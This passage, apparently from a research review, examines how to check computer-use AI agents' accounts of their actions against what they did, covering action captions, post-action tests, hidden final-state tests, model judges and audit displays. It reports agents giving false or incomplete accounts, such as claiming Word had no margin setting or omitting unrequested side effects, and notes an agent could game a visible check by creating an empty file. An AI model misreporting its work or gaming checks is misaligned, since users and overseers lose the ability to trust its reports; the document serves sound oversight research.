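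In one case, a participant wanted custom margins in Word. The agent didn't find the setting and falsely reported that Word had no such option. Users will probably discover a false "done" when they need the document, but if they believe that Word can't do something, they may never try again.

The researchers scored what the agents did but not whether participants noticed when an account was false, so the study doesn't measure how often blind users relied on the agents too much. Participants' behaviour doesn't suggest unquestioning trust. Some avoided using the agents for banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on types of task that had failed several times. When an agent fails on nearly half of all commands, the failures often remind users to be careful. A more reliable agent would give them fewer reminders, but checking its work would take just as much effort.

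Kodandaram and colleagues cite other work on accessible agents that points to similar difficulties. A 2026 study by Perera and colleagues found that blind people who use generative AI in spreadsheets often have to work hard to verify the results. A dataset by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues shows that agents perform worse when they have to operate a computer through assistive technology, as a blind user does.

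In interviews, the participants asked for descriptions of what had changed after an action, where they were, and what they could do next. A "clicked Save" message doesn't describe the state of the screen. They also wanted the agent to stop before doing anything hard to undo. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one of them said. In 2025, Peng and colleagues built an agent like this, called Morae, which pauses so that the user can make choices.

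A pause for approval gives a blind user real control only if the agent describes the action accurately. If the model mistakes "Delete" for "Archive", the user will be asked to approve archiving the file and will agree. A sighted user may see which button the agent is about to press. Screen-reader users would be safer if the software read out the button's label from the application alongside the model's description.

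## Ways to tie the commentary to what was done

When a screen reader speaks a button's own label, the user hears a description the model didn't write. Software can provide similar independent evidence at every stage of a step by recording which command it sent, what changed afterwards and how the run ended. A second model can then compare the agent's account with those records. Rewarding an agent during training for matching its words to its actions may make false sentences rarer, but users still won't know which sentences are false.

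### Captions written from the command

Ordinary code can fill in a caption such as "clicked at 412, 633" after it sends a command. The caption is then true even if the model announced something else, but readers can't tell from the coordinates alone which button was clicked.

Accessibility labels can supply the name of the control an agent clicks. Many applications describe their controls to the operating system so that screen readers can present them. A description may include the control's role (such as button or text field), name, state, position and supported actions. Just before a click at (412, 633), the program running the agent can look up the control there and then write "clicked the button 'Add to wish list'". A user who has just read "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" can then see the mismatch without opening a screenshot.

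The lookup can still name the wrong control if the page moves before the click arrives or another window is in the way. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source tool layer for desktop agents that often avoids this problem. Where an application allows it, Tactile triggers the control's own "press" action instead of clicking a position, so the label and the action belong to the same control. Otherwise it uses text recognised on the screen, and failing that, the image alone. It also records which kind of evidence it used, so a caption could read "clicked the text 'Add to cart'" without implying that the text was a button.

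Labels can mislead too. Liu and colleagues mention controls that have a role but no name, descriptions that are out of date, and listed actions that don't reliably change anything. Video timelines and remote desktops may expose few usable labels. A correct label can also be ambiguous, since a page of twenty kettles may have twenty buttons called "Add to cart". The label is whatever the site's developer wrote, so a user won't learn from "clicked 'Continue'" that the button starts a paid subscription.

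These captions take little time to produce. In one recorded run of an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting, Tactile took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds each time it read the application's controls. However, such a caption describes only the click, not its effect.

### A test after each action

At each step, Tactile observes the screen, selects a target, acts, and then reads the screen again to verify the result. It looks for evidence such as changed text, a closed window or a new item in a list. If the evidence is weak, Tactile records that instead of treating the step as confirmed.

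For the kettle, the test might be that the cart counter goes from 0 to 1. If the shop asks for a size and the counter stays at 0, the software can write "clicked 'Add to cart'; the cart counter did not change". The test should check for a change, not just a condition, because "the cart contains a kettle" would pass after a failed click if an earlier attempt had already put one there.

Catching a failure immediately also prevents the false sentences that would have followed it. In the earlier hypothetical, overlooked failures made about 5% of an agent's sentences false. A test that caught 80% of those failures would reduce that share to about 1%.

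Because most actions succeed, even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 3% of actions fail, and the test catches 80% of failures but also raises an alarm after 2% of successful actions. True alarms then occur on 2.4% of steps and false alarms on 1.9%, so nearly half of all alarms are false. An agent that clicked again after every alarm would sometimes repeat an action that had already worked, such as a purchase, so it should look again before clicking.

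The test also misses some failures. If it only checks that the counter went up, it will pass even when the agent adds a red kettle. Some applications give no feedback, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may then be unable to tell whether an action succeeded, failed or is still in progress.

With Tactile, the share of desktop tasks that OpenAI's Codex agent completed within 100 steps rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was 10.0 percentage points on tasks with well-described controls and 5.6 points on the others. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Tactile's verification part, and it measures whether the agent completed the task, not whether its account was true. A second comparison, of four agents on 96 tasks, is weaker evidence because its "with Tactile" score takes the best result for each task from three settings, one of which doesn't use Tactile. The score therefore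 couldn't have fallen even if Tactile didn't help.

### A hidden test of the final state

Another approach is to ignore the steps and check the result. Before the run, someone writes down a condition, such as "the cart contains exactly one blue kettle and no account settings have changed". Afterwards, a program checks the shop's stored data against it. Yin and colleagues scored agents this way on their copies of websites.

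Fixing the condition in advance prevents anyone from adapting it to what the agent did. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that a model tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour when it wrote them and scored the run in a single call. The condition should also be hidden from the agent, which might otherwise satisfy it without doing the task. If the condition is only that a file called "receipt.pdf" exists, the agent could create an empty one.

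The evaluator then has to compare the result with the agent's final report, because an agent can fail the task and accurately report that it failed.

Reading stored data can be much more accurate than judging from screenshots. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares both methods with human verdicts on the same 120 runs. The coded tests agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs, while a model judge agreed on 95. The judge could see only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest, whereas the coded tests could inspect the application's state directly.

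Coded tests can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes real agent failures from cases where the test rejects a result that satisfies the task or relies on an outdated reference. If a shop renames its blue kettle "navy", a test that checks for the old name will make an agent's true report look false.

A final-state test also reveals little about how the agent reached that state. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges for agents that handle customer transactions, notes that such a test can't locate where an agent's behaviour went wrong. The test would also miss the misdescribed login from the earlier examples.

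The main difficulty is getting access to the stored data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks read this data with privileges that real deployments may lack. A company whose agent enters invoices into its own accounting system can write one test and use it thousands of times. A shop is unlikely to let a customer's software query its database, but a separate program could sign in to the customer's account and read the cart. That is a weaker test, but it doesn't depend on what the agent says it did.

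### A second model that reads the record

If nobody has written a test, a second model can compare the commentary with the event log and screenshots. It could mark each sentence as supported, contradicted or impossible to check, then look for important actions that the commentary left out.

Such a judge needs more than the agent's final message. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. A model with 14 billion parameters received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. That might look like partial success, but the judge's input was identical for the faulty run and the original. Mohammadi therefore measures

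discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

which was zero for these faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of them and none of 100 clean runs. Screenshots of real websites are probably harder to check than the records of a simulated support desk.

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, comes closest to checking an agent's commentary. It writes criteria from the user's request alone, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the run once from the action history and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. A difference between the scores can reveal a claim that the screenshots don't support. In one case, the second scoring caught that an agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The verifier also checks separately for side effects,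 such as unrequested items in a cart.

Three studies give error rates for current judges on computer-use runs:

- Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge. They used 140 web runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.
- Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar requests. Swapping the two requests produced runs that looked complete but didn't do what the user had asked. The median run has 121 steps.
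- *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares a GPT-5.6-Terra judge with people on 80 tasks, each attempted three times.

| Judge | Tested on | Bad runs accepted (%) | Good runs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 140 runs / 106 runs | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 140 runs / 106 runs | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 140 runs / 106 runs | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |
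| GPT-5.5, using Codex | 528 hard cases | 10.0 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, using Claude Code | 528 hard cases | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 528 hard cases | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80 tasks | 0 | 25 |

The best judges rarely accept a bad run, but they reject between a quarter and a third of good ones. GPT-5.5 accepts 71.8% of good runs and 10.0% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7, so its acceptance would raise a 50% chance of success to 88%. The agents' own declarations of "done" had ratios between 1 and 3.4, though on different tasks.

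A judge's rejections are much less informative when the agent is usually right. If an agent succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates would reject 45 of the 50 failures and 268 of the successes. A user would have to recheck 313 runs, and 86% of those checks would find nothing wrong. In practice there might well be fewer runs to recheck, because these error rates come from Lù and colleagues' hard set, which contains runs that three other models often misjudged. GPT-5.5's accuracy, averaged between good and bad runs, was 80.9% on the hard set and 92.6% on 683 easier cases.

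A stronger model doesn't necessarily remove this trade-off. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, it accepted fewer of the bad runs in the 140-run set (10%, down from 45%) but rejected more of the good ones (44%, up from 24%).

None of these figures is an error rate for detecting false commentary. The judges compared runs with the user's request, and the *AgentHorizon* recordings contain no agent commentary because people made them. To test detection directly, researchers could borrow the swapping idea by replacing one sentence of a run's accurate commentary with a false one and measuring how much more often the judge flags the altered version. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rate depends on the runs it reads, so researchers would have to repeat the test for each agent.

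Omissions may be the hardest for such a judge to find. The main judges that Lù and colleagues tested were worst at identifying unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the agent had posted an unrequested update to a company's all-staff channel.

A judge can also repeat the agent's mistake. The chance that a false report gets through is

P(agent wrong) × P(judge accepts | agent wrong)

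If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all reports are false and accepted. If half of the errors come from a misleading page that also fools the judge every time, and the judge still accepts 10% of the rest, it accepts 55% of the errors, and the share rises to 2.75%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent and a judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A judge helps most when it reads evidence the agent did not use, such as the shopping cart after a reload.

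### The kettle order under all four checks

In the table, the user asked for one blue kettle. The captions include accessibility labels. The test after each action reads the page, and the final test reads the shop's stored data. The judge receives the commentary, the event log and the screenshots.

| Failure | Caption from the command | Test after the action | Hidden final test | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
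| The agent says "Adding to cart" but clicks "Add to wish list" | Names the wish-list button | Cart counter unchanged | Cart is empty | Can compare the sentence with the log |
| The click is right, but the shop wants a size first | Looks correct | Cart counter unchanged | Cart is empty | Can find the size message, if a screenshot shows it |
| The agent reports adding the kettle but never clicked | No caption | Nothing to test | Cart is empty | The log contains no click |
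| The agent also accepts marketing calls and doesn't say so | Names the "Accept" button | Passes | Fails only if the condition covers account settings | Can find the omission, but often misses side effects |
| The cart holds one kettle, but the report says two | Shows one click | Counter shows 1 | Passes; the error appears only if someone compares the report with the data | Can compare the report with the cart |
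| The shop shows "Saved" but discards the request | Looks correct | Passes if it relies on the message | Cart is empty | Misled if it sees only the message |
| The kettle is ordered, but the payment company later declines the card | Looks correct | Passes | Passes if it runs before the refusal or can't read the payment record | Sees only the confirmation |

The last two rows show a limit that better models can't remove. If the page looks the same whether or not the shop saved the item, its likelihood ratio is 1, and no check that reads only that page can distinguish the two cases. Reloading the cart may show whether the item was saved, because it requires a new response from the server, but it won't help if the cart page is also forged by the server.

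The declined card is harder to check. At the time of the final test, the card may not have been refused yet, or the only record of the refusal may be on a server that the program can't read. Combining all four checks wouldn't help, because none of them has the evidence. The checker therefore needs a third answer, besides "pass" and "fail", for cases it can't settle. Someone also has to look again later, perhaps by reading the card statement.

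### Records made for people

Event logs are of little use to someone who can't read them. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands, install add-ons and change files. Participants were often unsure what such an agent might have changed. They wanted a record afterwards of what it had touched and what remained, as well as warnings beforehand.

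Peng and Li's answer is AgentTrace, a prototype display with five views:

- The order of the agent's actions.
- The files, services and other resources it touched.
- The permission and account it used for each action.
- What led to the action, such as the user's request or a web page.
- The changes that remained after the task.

The last view would also help in the shop, where a line such as "Marketing calls: switched on" would show a change that the agent's report had left out.

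Twelve other people then reviewed three finished tasks, once with AgentTrace and once with an ordinary summary and a simplified log. In one task, the agent got a software project running but also edited system settings.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the run answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
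| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

Confidence and performance both rose with AgentTrace, whereas the redesigned Magentic-UI summaries raised confidence in wrong answers without improving accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that AgentTrace shows events instead of repeating the agent's claims.

AgentTrace is a mockup. Peng and Li prepared the traces themselves, and the design assumes that a complete action log already exists. The study therefore shows that people understand a good record better when it is well organised, but it doesn't show that software can produce such a record from a real run. Each person also saw every task twice. The researchers varied the order, but people may still have remembered facts from the first viewing.

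The timeline groups small operations under names such as "install dependencies". If a model writes those names, then like the agent's commentary, they may not match what was done, so a user needs to be able to open each group and see the commands.

A user can also inspect the record while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, Pista shows an explanation, the formula it applied, and the cells the formula reads and fills. The user can question or correct the step before the agent continues.

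Spreadsheets suit this approach because the formula is the executed action and a person can read it. One formula may fill 500 cells, and checking it is much easier than checking 500 numbers. A click on a website has no readable equivalent, and the closest substitute might be a short record of what changed in the application, such as "cart: 0 → 1 blue kettle, $34.90".

In the main study, 16 people each completed one task with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

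| Measure | All at once | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Participants clearly understood what the agent did better with Pista, but they completed about the same share of the work. They also found slightly more issues, although the count includes some that the tool itself detected, and the paper reports no significance test. Only six of the 16 used the feature that displays formulas and data ranges, so most of the improvement in understanding probably came from the pauses and explanations. The model writes those explanations, so a user who reads "adds up the prices" without looking at the formula is still trusting the model's commentary.

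Pausing takes time and attention, and its benefit may fade if people get used to approving steps. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The hour-long sessions were too short to show whether other users would also check less after the agent had been right for weeks.
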